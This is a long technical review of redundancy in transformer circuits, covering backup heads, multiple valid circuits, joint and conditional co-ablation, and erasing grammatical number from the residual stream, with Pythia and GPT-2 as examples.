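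The researchers made other choices by hand. They picked 21 candidate neurons, some by relevance patching and some by how closely their output matched the direction for number, then dropped the three whose removal had the least effect. They say that a better or smaller circuit may exist and that theirs is not the complete mechanism. Their circuit describes one route well, and the ablation figures show how much of the gap that route explains.

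In one test for hidden copies of the circuit, the researchers left the circuit alone and replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons in the search area with those from random sentences. The gap was 3.68 when the donor sentence had a subject of the same grammatical number and 3.54 when it had the opposite number. If those neurons had contained an equally strong second copy, the difference should have been much larger. The test would not have detected a backup that is inactive in the intact model or a second route through another head.

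### Circuits of heads and blocks

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had earlier followed agreement and three other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside it received corrupted activations.

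They found that circuits did not generally shrink during training. Circuit sizes sometimes stayed stable and sometimes fluctuated considerably, with no clear pattern by task or model. This doesn't contradict the neuron counts, because an MLP block counts as one node however many of its neurons matter. The search also selected circuits only for faithfulness, so it could have left out duplicate components at any checkpoint.

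Larger models tended to have larger agreement circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the average number of nodes. Tigges and colleagues think bigger models spread the same role over more heads. That would give them more opportunity for redundancy, although each head could equally be doing a smaller share of the work instead of duplicating what other heads do.

On the task with names, they also tested whether the model kept solving the problem in the same way. In Pythia-160m, one head began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the overall procedure remained stable. They suggest, but did not test, that self-repair may help keep performance steady during such changes. They did not check whether the procedure for agreement also remains stable, so the best evidence that it survives a change of heads is the rerouting in Pythia-1b.

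Other model families may develop differently. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In Pythia 1B, some of the earliest induction heads later stopped doing this and other heads started, whereas in OLMo 1B new heads started and none stopped. Dependence on a circuit can also fall late in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2-1B, the necessity of a circuit for the names task was 50% to 70% for most of training but 9% to 13% after a final phase on selected data.

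### From Pythia to GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, is close in size to Pythia-410m, but that is not enough to predict its agreement mechanism. The ten Pythia-410m models share an architecture and a source of data, yet their leading heads ended with scores from 32% to 88% and their neuron counts ranged from 6 to 255. GPT-2 Medium could resemble any of these models or none of them, and another GPT-2 Medium trained with a different seed might have a different mechanism.

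The Pythia results show how a search like Lepori and colleagues', which tested one block at a time and measured accuracy, could miss a fairly compact mechanism. The ten subject neurons in Pythia-1b's circuit lie in seven layers, with at most two in any MLP block. Removing a pair of them might change few verbs. Removing L13 H7 would do far more damage, but the average gap of 1.15 suggests that many verbs would still be correct. A null result in GPT-2 Medium is therefore compatible with either one dominant route plus some weaker ones or several equal copies.

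Concentration in Pythia also does not imply that GPT-2 Medium lost whatever redundancy it began with. Establishing that would require the same counts over GPT-2 Medium's own training. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier project that retrained GPT-2 at this size with several seeds and saved 600 checkpoints from each run. Researchers could use those models to test whether the architecture tends towards a dominant head, but not to determine which arrangement the original GPT-2 Medium ended up with.

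## What does redundancy do to circuit-based explanations?

Researchers who publish a circuit usually want to conclude that it performs the task, that removing it would remove the ability, and that the components outside it don't matter. Redundancy can undermine each of these conclusions even when the measurements are correct.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits in the same model can each perform the task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subgraph on its own and found 85 that made no errors.

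Each of these circuits also had many possible interpretations. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the same neurons may fit either description. When the researchers read a neuron as a logic gate if its activations cleanly separated the gate's 0s from its 1s, the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't yield a single explanation either. The researchers chose two algorithms in advance and looked for neurons that responded to swaps as the algorithms' intermediate steps should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and together they could be assigned to neurons in 159 different ways.

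When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so perfect accuracy is easier to reach than on a language task.

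Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2 on the task with names. Their search learns which of about 32,500 connections to keep while setting all the others to zero. To find a second circuit, they penalised the search for reusing connections from the first:

loss = task error + penalty for size + penalty for incompleteness + penalty for overlap

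The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections. When they excluded any one of the three, the search still found good alternatives.

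They conclude that several mechanisms for the task operate side by side in normal use, unlike backup heads, which compensate after an ablation. But when they deleted the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, although 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the two circuits were independent copies, the second should have kept the model accurate. The 96 shared connections may include some that both circuits need, or the rest of the model, when it isn't set to zero, may interfere with the second circuit.

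The search could also have found a circuit that the intact model doesn't use, because it could keep any connections that gave the right answer with about 96% of the model's connections removed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more than one circuit can perform the task, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses two mechanisms.

### How a preference for small circuits discards a copy

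One way to choose among several working circuits is to take the smallest, which in the toy model keeps only one of the two copies. Suppose a search gives each circuit a penalty equal to its shortfall from the full gap of 3.6, plus 0.1 per component. A circuit with both copies and their reader has a penalty of 0.3, and dropping either copy lowers it to 0.2.

The same search would keep a block that supplies a share of 1.2, because dropping it removes a penalty of 0.1 but adds one of 1.2. The finished circuit contains no sign that a duplicate existed.

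Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity was not enough to identify a single explanation in their networks. They also ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more node. Chen, Jin and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks that reward good performance with as few components as possible, because such benchmarks assume that one essential core exists.

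Even published circuits are often not minimal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, localises it and contains no unnecessary connections. They applied the tests to two circuits built into artificial transformers and four that researchers had found in trained models.

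To test whether a connection was necessary, they removed it from the circuit and measured how much performance changed. They also added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one connection from each. Removing a necessary connection should change performance more than at least 90% of these random removals do. Two of the four discovered circuits passed, one that continues repeated sequences and one that completes documentation for computer code. Both come from very small transformers. The circuits for names and for comparing years, both in GPT-2 Small, failed. In the years task, the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the names circuit and about 50% from the years circuit without making either less faithful.

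Connections that can be removed from a circuit without lowering its faithfulness may be useless, but they may also carry spare copies of a signal. If a circuit contains two copies of a signal, removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time labels both as unnecessary. Cutting connections while faithfulness holds steady would then turn a complete circuit into an incomplete one.

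Wang and colleagues' original criterion for the names circuit avoids this problem. As Shi and colleagues describe it, a component belongs in the circuit if adding it makes a significant difference after some other set of components has been removed. Each of two redundant copies qualifies, because it matters when the other is missing. But someone has to find the right set to remove, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

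### What deleting a circuit proves

A faithful circuit can fail the deletion test because a copy omitted from the circuit keeps producing the behaviour. But an incomplete circuit can pass the test if it contains one copy and the component that reads both, because deleting that component also blocks the omitted copy's signal. The test therefore reveals an omitted copy only if its signal can reach the output without passing through any deleted component.

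Shi and colleagues used a stricter test than loss of accuracy. They deleted each circuit and checked whether the remaining model's performance across inputs was statistically independent of the intact model's. If the remaining model still does better on inputs the intact model handles well, it retains some relevant information. Of the four discovered circuits, only the one for repeated sequences passed.

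None of the four circuits passed the test of preserved behaviour, which requires a circuit to beat the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs. A circuit that is consistently weaker than the model therefore fails, even if the gap is small.

The circuits still did much better than random ones. The names and years circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Deleting any of the four circuits also did more damage than deleting random connections from outside it. But when the deleted activations were replaced with ones from altered prompts, deleting the names or years circuit did more damage than deleting the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that deletion damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit. They also note that passing one of their strict tests means only that there was no evidence of failure, and they did not measure how often the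 tests fail to detect a real failure.

The damage may not be specific to the task either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that ablating one task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks harms an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. These circuits consist largely of the same MLP blocks, so they can be too coarse to isolate a task. Ablating a task's circuit of neurons harms that task far more than ablating another task's circuit does. However, only a small part of each example's neuron circuit recurs from one example to the next, so such a circuit can be too fine to describe the task as a whole.

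### When different circuits are one mechanism

Most circuit searches average importance scores over a whole dataset. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this produces a single circuit even if the model handles different examples in different ways. Suppose a model uses one component to carry the subject's number in half of the sentences and another component in the rest. Each component would have an average necessity of 50%, the same as if both supplied half of the gap in every sentence.

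The opposite mistake is to infer different mechanisms from different circuits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested for this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. Their main task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and they repeated the central tests on subject-verb agreement. In the agreement prompts, a noun of the opposite grammatical number came between the subject and "is" or "are", and both nouns came from the same frequency band.

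They ran ACDC three times for each band, with new sentences each time, and measured how much two circuits overlapped:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

The table shows the agreement results for the three bands in which the researchers could match noun length. The last column shows how much more accurate a circuit was on its own band than on the other two.

| Model | Average connections in circuit | Overlap, different bands | Overlap, same band | Advantage on own band |
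|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 99 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.2 points |
| Pythia-410m | 133 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.9 points |
| Pythia-1b | 151 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.8 points |
| Pythia-1.4b | 386 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 1.1 points |

Repeated searches using nouns from the same frequency band found circuits that differed almost as much as those from searches using different bands, so most of the variation came from the search rather than from noun frequency. Pythia-410m was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on the band used to find them after correction for multiple tests.

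To see whether the differences between circuits mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all bands and added those found for only one band. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on own band

A value near 1 means the added connections help all bands equally. The values ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for agreement and from 0.81 to 0.97 for the copying task. In the copying task, the researchers also swapped the residual stream at the final position between sentences from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the prediction followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both sentences came from the same band. They did not repeat this swap for agreement.

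These tests can detect different mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table, depending on a cue. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency of −0.06).

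They also found that, for agreement, the connections that appeared in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, while those that appeared in all five did much worse. Redundancy may explain this. If two connections carry the same signal and each search keeps one of them at random, all five searches keep the same one only 1 time in 16, so the connections common to all five usually include neither. But one of the two must appear in at least three of the five circuits, so the majority set always carries the signal. Many small contributions close to the search's cut-off could also produce this pattern.

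Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three explanations: the search is unstable, several subgraphs describe the same mechanism equally well, or the model has several independent pathways. Their results support the first two. The results are consistent with the third but don't demonstrate it, and the researchers say that demonstrating it would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

Deleting a single agreement circuit reduced accuracy to below 1%, but this does not necessarily rule out a second pathway. A model with no information about the subject should get about half the verbs right unless something biases it towards the wrong form, as the noun between the subject and verb can. If the replacement activations carry the opposite grammatical number, they can also cancel the signal from a surviving copy, so that the intervening noun determines the verb.

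The way researchers run a circuit also affects how complete it looks. They can keep only the selected connections, or they can keep every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one selected connection. In the copying task, the second method raised the measured accuracy of the core shared by all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. This method restores connections that the search left out, including any duplicates among them, so a circuit that works under it may depend on paths missing from its diagram.

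### Components that only seem irrelevant

A component whose ablation has no effect may still matter, even if the model has no copy of it. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

Similarly, in "The keys to the cabinet", one attention head could copy "singular" from "cabinet" to the position where the model predicts the verb, while a later component cancels that signal whenever it appears. Removing the head would then leave the preference for "are" unchanged, but an explanation of how the model handles distractors such as "cabinet" would have to include both components.

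An ablation that has no effect therefore supports only the conclusion that the output did not need the component on the tested inputs, with the rest of the model free to respond. Some researchers may accept a few missing components to keep the search practical, but Mueller argues that the omissions may not be random. If models encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, searches will systematically give incomplete accounts of the more redundantly encoded ones.

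### Explaining an intact model and predicting a damaged one

A defender of circuits can reply that a circuit describes how the intact model produces its output, not what the model would do with a component removed. If one head carries the information that "keys" is plural to the verb position, that helps explain why the model predicted "are", even if another head would have carried it had the first been removed.

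This reply works well for a primary component with a standby. The standby contributes nothing in the intact run, so a circuit can omit it without leaving out anything that happened. The reply is weaker for two copies, because both are active and both reach the reader. A circuit with only one copy shows what would have been enough to produce "are", but not everything that did produce it. The reply also assumes that the intact model uses the proposed route. Showing that the circuit works with everything else set to zero doesn't establish this.

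Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. They compare this with classical mechanics, in which the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison holds only where the competing explanations make the same predictions. If two circuits each contain a different copy of a redundant component, their predictions match for every sentence in the intact model but differ when someone removes one of the copies.

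How complete a circuit must be depends on its purpose. A circuit that explains a particular prediction has to include the components that contributed to it, but can leave out inactive backups. If the purpose is to make the model smaller and faster, one working path is enough, since the aim is to discard duplicates.

Predicting behaviour on new sentences requires a circuit with more components, because a component that does little on the test sentences may matter on others. Mueller recommends including some components that influence other components, even if the output doesn't change when they are removed.

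Finding one sufficient path is also not enough for editing a model, because changing one copy of a signal leaves the old value in the other. Mueller suggests that overlooking causes like this second copy may partly explain why edits based on located components often fail to generalise.

Removing an ability requires disabling every route that can sustain it, including routes that become active only after the main one is gone. Yao and colleagues' circuit explains most of the agreement gap in Pythia-1b, but ablating it would be a poor way to remove agreement, because the remaining gap still favours the correct verb.

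Establishing that a model lacks an ability is even harder. A failed search for a circuit isn't enough, because the search may have missed redundant routes. Deleting a known circuit and seeing the behaviour disappear is better evidence, but only for the inputs tested. A remaining route that was too weak to determine the verb in the tested sentences may be strong enough in others, such as those with no distractor.

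## What can removing several components together reveal?

Joint ablation, or ablating two or more components in the same run, can reveal redundancy that one-at-a-time ablation misses, such as two full copies of the subject's number. Choosing which components to remove together is difficult. A model has far too many possible sets to try them all, and removing a very large set can break the model so badly that agreement fails for unrelated reasons.

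A model with n components has 2ⁿ − 1 sets that could be removed. For the 384 attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, that number has 116 digits. Testing only small sets takes far less time. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues report that ablating each of those heads in turn took 19 seconds on one GPU with 48 prompts. At that speed, all 73,536 pairs would take about an hour, all 9.4 million triples more than five days, and all sets of four about 17 months.

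### Interactions between components

Let L(a) be the loss in the agreement gap when an experimenter ablates component a, and L(a, b) the loss when a and b are both gone. The pairwise interaction is the part of the joint loss that the two single losses don't predict:

interaction(a, b) = L(a, b) − L(a) − L(b)

In the toy model with a gap of 3.6, removing one of two copies leaves the gap unchanged and removing both lowers it by 3.6, so the interaction is 3.6. When two blocks each contribute 1.2, removing one lowers the gap by 1.2 and removing both lowers it by 2.4, so the interaction is 0. Removing either or both inputs to an AND gate lowers the gap by the full 3.6, so the interaction is 3.6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −3.6. A primary component and its standby have the same interaction as two copies, so a positive value indicates redundancy but not which kind.

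Pairs are not always enough. If the model has three copies, removing any two leaves the third, and every pairwise interaction is 0. The redundancy appears only in the three-way interaction:

interaction(a, b, c) = L(a, b, c) − L(a, b) − L(a, c) − L(b, c) + L(a) + L(b) + L(c)

Here the first term is 3.6 and all the others are 0. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 Medium would not reveal such a trio.

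The choice of measure can also make components appear to interact when they don't. In the toy sentence with a distractor, removing two of the three shares reduces the gap by exactly the sum of the reductions from removing each alone, so their interaction is 0. Accuracy, however, falls only after the second removal, so by that measure the shares look just like copies.

### How conditional co-ablation works

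Gong and colleagues avoid searching every set of components by starting with a primary set, a group already known to be important. With their method, conditional co-ablation, they look for components that become more important once the primary set is removed. They developed it on GPT-2 Small's task with names, using the three name mover heads as the primary set and checking their results against the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had found.

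For a primary set S and each candidate component u, the method takes five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate u alone and record the change, δz(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Ablate all of S together and record the new logits, z(S).
4. Ablate u as well and record the further change, δz(u | S) = z(S) − z(S ∪ {u}).
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown:

growth(u) = E[δz(u | S)] − E[δz(u)]

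E is the size of a change in the logits, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, the size is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the intact model gave each word, so changes to likely words count more. Raising every logit equally has a size of 0 because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Calculating E doesn't require knowing the right answer.

In the toy model, copies and standby components show large growth, while a share shows none because its effect is the same in both conditions. The subtraction in the last step keeps a component that had always mattered from ranking alongside the backups.

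The method requires two runs of the prompts for each candidate. For the 141 heads in GPT-2 Small that are not name movers, the total is 283 runs, plus one on the intact model. Measuring each candidate's interaction with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and would still miss interactions among three or more heads.

### Two propositions

Gong and colleagues first prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. There is a model with two candidates, b and n, that have the same activation, the same influence on the output according to its derivative, and the same effect when ablated alone, yet

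E[δz(b)] = E[δz(n)] = 0, while E[δz(b | S)] > 0 and E[δz(n | S)] = 0

Their proof constructs an example. The logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q) × a] × w

where w is the change in logits that produces the behaviour, a is the activation of b, and q is 1 with the primary set present and 0 without it. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b does. Once q is 0, the bracket equals a, and b alone sustains the behaviour. The other candidate, n, doesn't appear in the formula, so it never matters.

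The proposition shows that such a case is possible, but not that real backups are this well hidden. It also covers only measurements of one component at a time. Comparing components in the intact model can still distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head, and it largely did in GPT-2 Small.

Their second proposition says what the growth in effect consists of. For any set T, the general interaction is

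I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) × δz(A), summed over all subsets A of T

where δz(A) is the change in logits when every component in A is gone, and |A| is the number of components in A. For two or three components, this is the same calculation as above. The proposition states that

δz(u | S) − δz(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over all non-empty subsets R of S

The change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all interactions that involve the candidate and at least one member of the primary set. With three name movers, there are seven such interactions: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. We can prove this by writing δz(u | S) as δz(S ∪ {u}) − δz(S) and expanding both terms into interactions. The interactions that don't involve u appear in both terms and cancel.

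This way, the method can find a third copy that no pairwise test would reveal, provided the other two are in the primary set. But it measures only the total, so a positive and a negative interaction can cancel, and it doesn't show which name mover a backup replaces. The identity holds for any model, with or without backups, so only experiments can show whether real components behave this way.

### Name movers and backups

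Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the two groups of heads separately and then together. In the intact model, the logit for the right name was 2.57 higher than the logit for the wrong name.

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together lowers the margin by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects, whereas the effects of removing random sets of the same size are roughly additive. If each group counts as one component, the interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. This is good evidence that the groups compensate for each other. They are not the whole mechanism, because a margin of 1.27, about half the original, remains after all 11 heads are removed.

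Heads other than the backups also respond when the name movers are removed. In the intact model, the name movers directly add 2.52 to the margin, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. Without the name movers, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39, increases of 1.11 and 1.16. Some of the other heads' increase may come from heads that merely oppose the right name less, as the negative name movers did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

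The researchers tested the ranking using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, scored 0.758. Conditional co-ablation also scored well above the best competing method that measures single heads in the intact model, though the third version of the paper gives two figures for that method, 0.815 in the abstract and 0.665 in the appendix.

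Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight backups were in the top eight places on the list, and six were in the top 20. Two simpler methods did about as well without removing anything. The first picked out heads whose output rose and fell in size with that of the name movers (AUC 0.93), and the second picked out heads that attended to the right name (0.96). The second requires knowing in advance what a name mover does.

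The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does. The researchers tested this by scoring 5,000 random groups of three heads and keeping the 16 that came closest to the name movers in damage to the task, change in the logits and depth in the model. Using these groups as the primary sets gave an AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

LayerNorm's rescaling could also produce false backups. When the researchers held LayerNorm's statistics at their intact values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983. Rescaling therefore contributed a little to the backups' growth but mostly added noise from other heads.

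### Freezing the heads that respond

Finding the backups doesn't show that their response keeps the right name ahead, so Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers and freezing selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, which kept those heads from responding. Freezing the eight known backups removed a further 0.57 of the margin. Freezing the eight heads that ranked highest for growth removed 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random results varied widely.

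Freezing the backups would not have lowered the margin if they were copies whose output never changed. But the drop doesn't prove that they take over the name movers' function. Freezing a head at its original strength would also lower the margin if the head normally works against the right name and does so less after the removal. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method lowered the margin by 1.36, even though none of them were known backups.

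The average damage from ablating a backup also rose gradually as the researchers reduced the name movers' output, from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.076 at half strength and 0.104 at zero. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' view that supposed backups respond to the signal all along instead of switching on when it disappears.

A further test compared the effect of removing the name movers from a circuit with the effect of removing them from the full model. For a circuit without the backups, the two effects differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit cut the difference to 0.24, but with eight random heads the difference was 0.50. These figures come from the detailed results in the paper's third version. The abstract of that version reports a fall from 0.75 to 0.21, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear, although both sets of figures show one.

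### Copying in other models

No other model has a set of known answers to check against, as GPT-2 Small does, so Gong and colleagues tested eight more models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on how well they continued repeated random sequences. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four heads with ten random ones, by a factor of 1.9 to 22.

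Random heads are easy to beat, though. Choosing the next ten strongest induction heads did more damage in three of the eight models, and a gradient-based method did slightly better on average. The test also measures total damage instead of interaction between heads, so ten heads that each supply an ordinary share of the copying ability would do well even if none were backups.

The researchers checked whether a head's growth in GPT-2 Small predicts how much it contributes to recovery, which they measured by freezing each head by itself. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations of primary set and prompt format, but it averaged only 0.12 across all 12. The evidence that the method finds backups is therefore strong for one circuit in one small model and much weaker elsewhere.

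### The smallest group whose removal destroys a behaviour

Another way to measure redundancy is to count how many components an experimenter must remove together before a behaviour disappears. In the toy model, the count is two for the copies and three for the shares. The count means little unless the experimenter restricts which components are eligible, because removing the single component that takes input from both copies also destroys agreement. The count alone also can't distinguish copies from shares. To do that, the experimenter must measure agreement after each removal, since it stays flat until the last copy is removed but falls steadily as shares are removed.

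*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) used a related approach to study how small language models copy a number from their written arithmetic into the final answer. It ranked heads by how strongly they attended to that number, then zero-ablated the top-ranked heads together. Removing one head from a Gemma model lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points, but a Qwen model's performance dropped sharply only after about 14 or 15 heads were removed.

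Copies would produce the late drop in Qwen, but shares can too if the measure is accuracy. Removing heads in order of attention gives only an upper limit on how many must be removed to cause the drop, because some of the removed heads may be irrelevant and a smaller combination might do the same damage.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, instead counts only heads that are individually necessary just after an ability first appears in training. Across seven abilities in Pythia models, removing one such head left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random other head left all of it. The apparent lack of redundancy follows partly from the definition, because if two heads were perfect copies, neither would be individually necessary and neither would be counted.

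The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its measurements apply to the moment an ability forms, before later training can add duplicates. Dong also reports that one causal test was inconclusive because an early-forming part of the circuit was redundant. In a separate experiment, small networks used a two-part shortcut to solve a task designed to need three parts, and Dong withdrew the affected measurements. The episode shows that a count of parts can easily be wrong. The 17% figure is best taken as evidence that some heads are indispensable at first, not as a measure of redundancy in fully trained models.

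### Controls for general damage

The more components an experimenter removes together, the harder it is to tell whether the behaviour depended on those components in particular. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) illustrates this with a small set and a large one. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's benefit from repetition. The study also divided heads into groups it calls communities and removed the whole community in which the induction heads were concentrated.

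In GPT-2 Large, this community contained 184 of the 720 heads. Removing it eliminated 108.5% of the benefit, while removing control sets of the same size eliminated 20% to 24%, so the community mattered more than other heads. But removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 120. A model this impaired is bad at nearly everything, so part of the damage was general.

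Controls also become harder to build as sets grow. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of 1,024 heads, and removing it eliminated 97.1% of the benefit. Removing the same number of heads from outside the community eliminated 2.9%. That control did not match the community layer by layer, and no non-overlapping set could, because the community included more than half of the heads in 17 layers. The closest layer-matched control eliminated 90.5% of the benefit, but it shared 222 heads with the community, so comparing the two reveals little about either set.

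Removing the same number of heads may not do the same amount of damage. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared a set of 130 heads that respond to repetition with random sets of only 25 heads each, which did similar damage and had the same distribution across layers. Removing the 130 heads lowered accuracy on the task but degraded the model's representation of the relevant concept less than removing the random heads did, a difference that measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed.

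For agreement, a matching control would remove a random set of heads, chosen so that the loss on ordinary text rises as much as it does when the heads under study are removed. If the agreement gap fell as far in the control, the joint ablation would be weak evidence of where the model carries the subject's number.

### Agreement without a known primary set

Gong and colleagues took only 39 seconds to run conditional co-ablation on all 384 heads in GPT-2 Medium with 48 prompts, so the method should be fast enough to use on agreement. But it needs a primary set, and researchers have not established one for agreement in this model. Lepori and colleagues' search can't supply it, because they found no set of neurons whose removal did substantial damage. Gong and colleagues say that finding the primary set is a separate problem.

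On the names task, starting from just one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94, so the primary set doesn't have to be complete. But adding one irrelevant head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, adding four lowered it to 0.74, and using only wrong heads made the ranking useless. An experimenter could treat each head in GPT-2 Medium as the primary set in turn, which amounts to testing all pairs. This would find two heads that compensate for each other but not three, and it would miss any copies in MLP neurons.

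The standard score is also poorly suited to agreement because it counts changes to every word in the vocabulary. For each of the eight backups on the names task, less than 1% of the measured effect lay along the contrast between the right and wrong names. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head could gain a lot of influence over words such as "in" or "that" without affecting the choice between "are" and "is". Measuring each candidate's effect on the agreement gap would avoid this problem. The second proposition would still hold, because the gap is a difference between two logits.

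## Which experiments would separate redundancy from the absence of a circuit?

Ablation experiments depend on choosing the right components, and conditional co-ablation needs an important set to start from. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the information that components write instead of removing the components. However many components of GPT-2 Medium supply the subject's number, they must write it to the residual stream before later components can use it. Changing the number there should therefore change the verb. If the model has no variable for subject number, the same intervention should have little effect on the verb.

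### Erasing number from the residual stream

Amnesic probing erases the information about a variable from a model's activations, then measures how the model's behaviour changes. Lepori and colleagues tested it with LEACE, which fits an affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) to remove everything a linear classifier could use to recover the variable.

Grammatical number has only two values, which makes the operation simple. A linear classifier recovers number from the difference between the average vector for singular subjects and the average vector for plural ones. Suppose these averages differ along a direction d of length 1 and have the midpoint m. The eraser moves every vector to the midpoint along that direction and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

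new vector = old vector − ((old vector − m) · d) × d

In the toy model with two copies, each copy adds 1 along d for a plural subject, so the total is 2. Erasure sets the total to 0, and the agreement gap falls from 3.6 to 0. The result is the same if the subject's number comes from three shares or from 36 noisy neurons, because the eraser acts on their sum.

If number is erased only in layer 10, however, a head in layer 18 could read "keys" again and write "plural" at the position of "cabinet", so the eraser has to act in all later layers as well. Erasure can also come too late to affect the output. In a one-layer transformer that Lepori and colleagues trained to compute a² − b² (modulo 113), erasing −b² after the attention block destroyed the model's performance, but erasing it after the MLP block left accuracy at 99.9%, presumably because the model had already used it.

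The main objection to erasure is that it can also remove other information, and the same model is an example. It could have computed a² − b² by squaring each input or by multiplying a + b by a − b, and several methods indicated that it squared the inputs. Erasing a² or −b² after the attention block cut accuracy from 100% to 1.8%. But erasing a + b or a − b, which the model did not seem to compute, still cut accuracy to about 35%.

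Erasing b² also damaged performance on the a² + b task, which doesn't require b². Because b determines b², removing every linear trace of b² destroys information about b. A researcher who relied on erasure would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model used b².

This objection is weaker for grammatical number. Modulo 113, b² takes 57 different values, and erasing it can require removing up to 56 dimensions. Number takes only two values, so erasing it requires removing just one of the 1,024 dimensions in GPT-2 Medium's residual stream. That dimension could still mix number with something else, for example if plural subjects in the test sentences refer to people more often than singular subjects do. Researchers can check for this by erasing another two-valued property of the same nouns, such as whether they refer to people, and by measuring the loss on ordinary text.

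Linear erasure can also remove too little. Suppose half of the singular subjects have the value 2 along some direction, the other half have −2, and all plural subjects have 0. Both averages are 0, so linear erasure removes nothing. But a few neurons that respond to the absolute value could still distinguish singular from plural.

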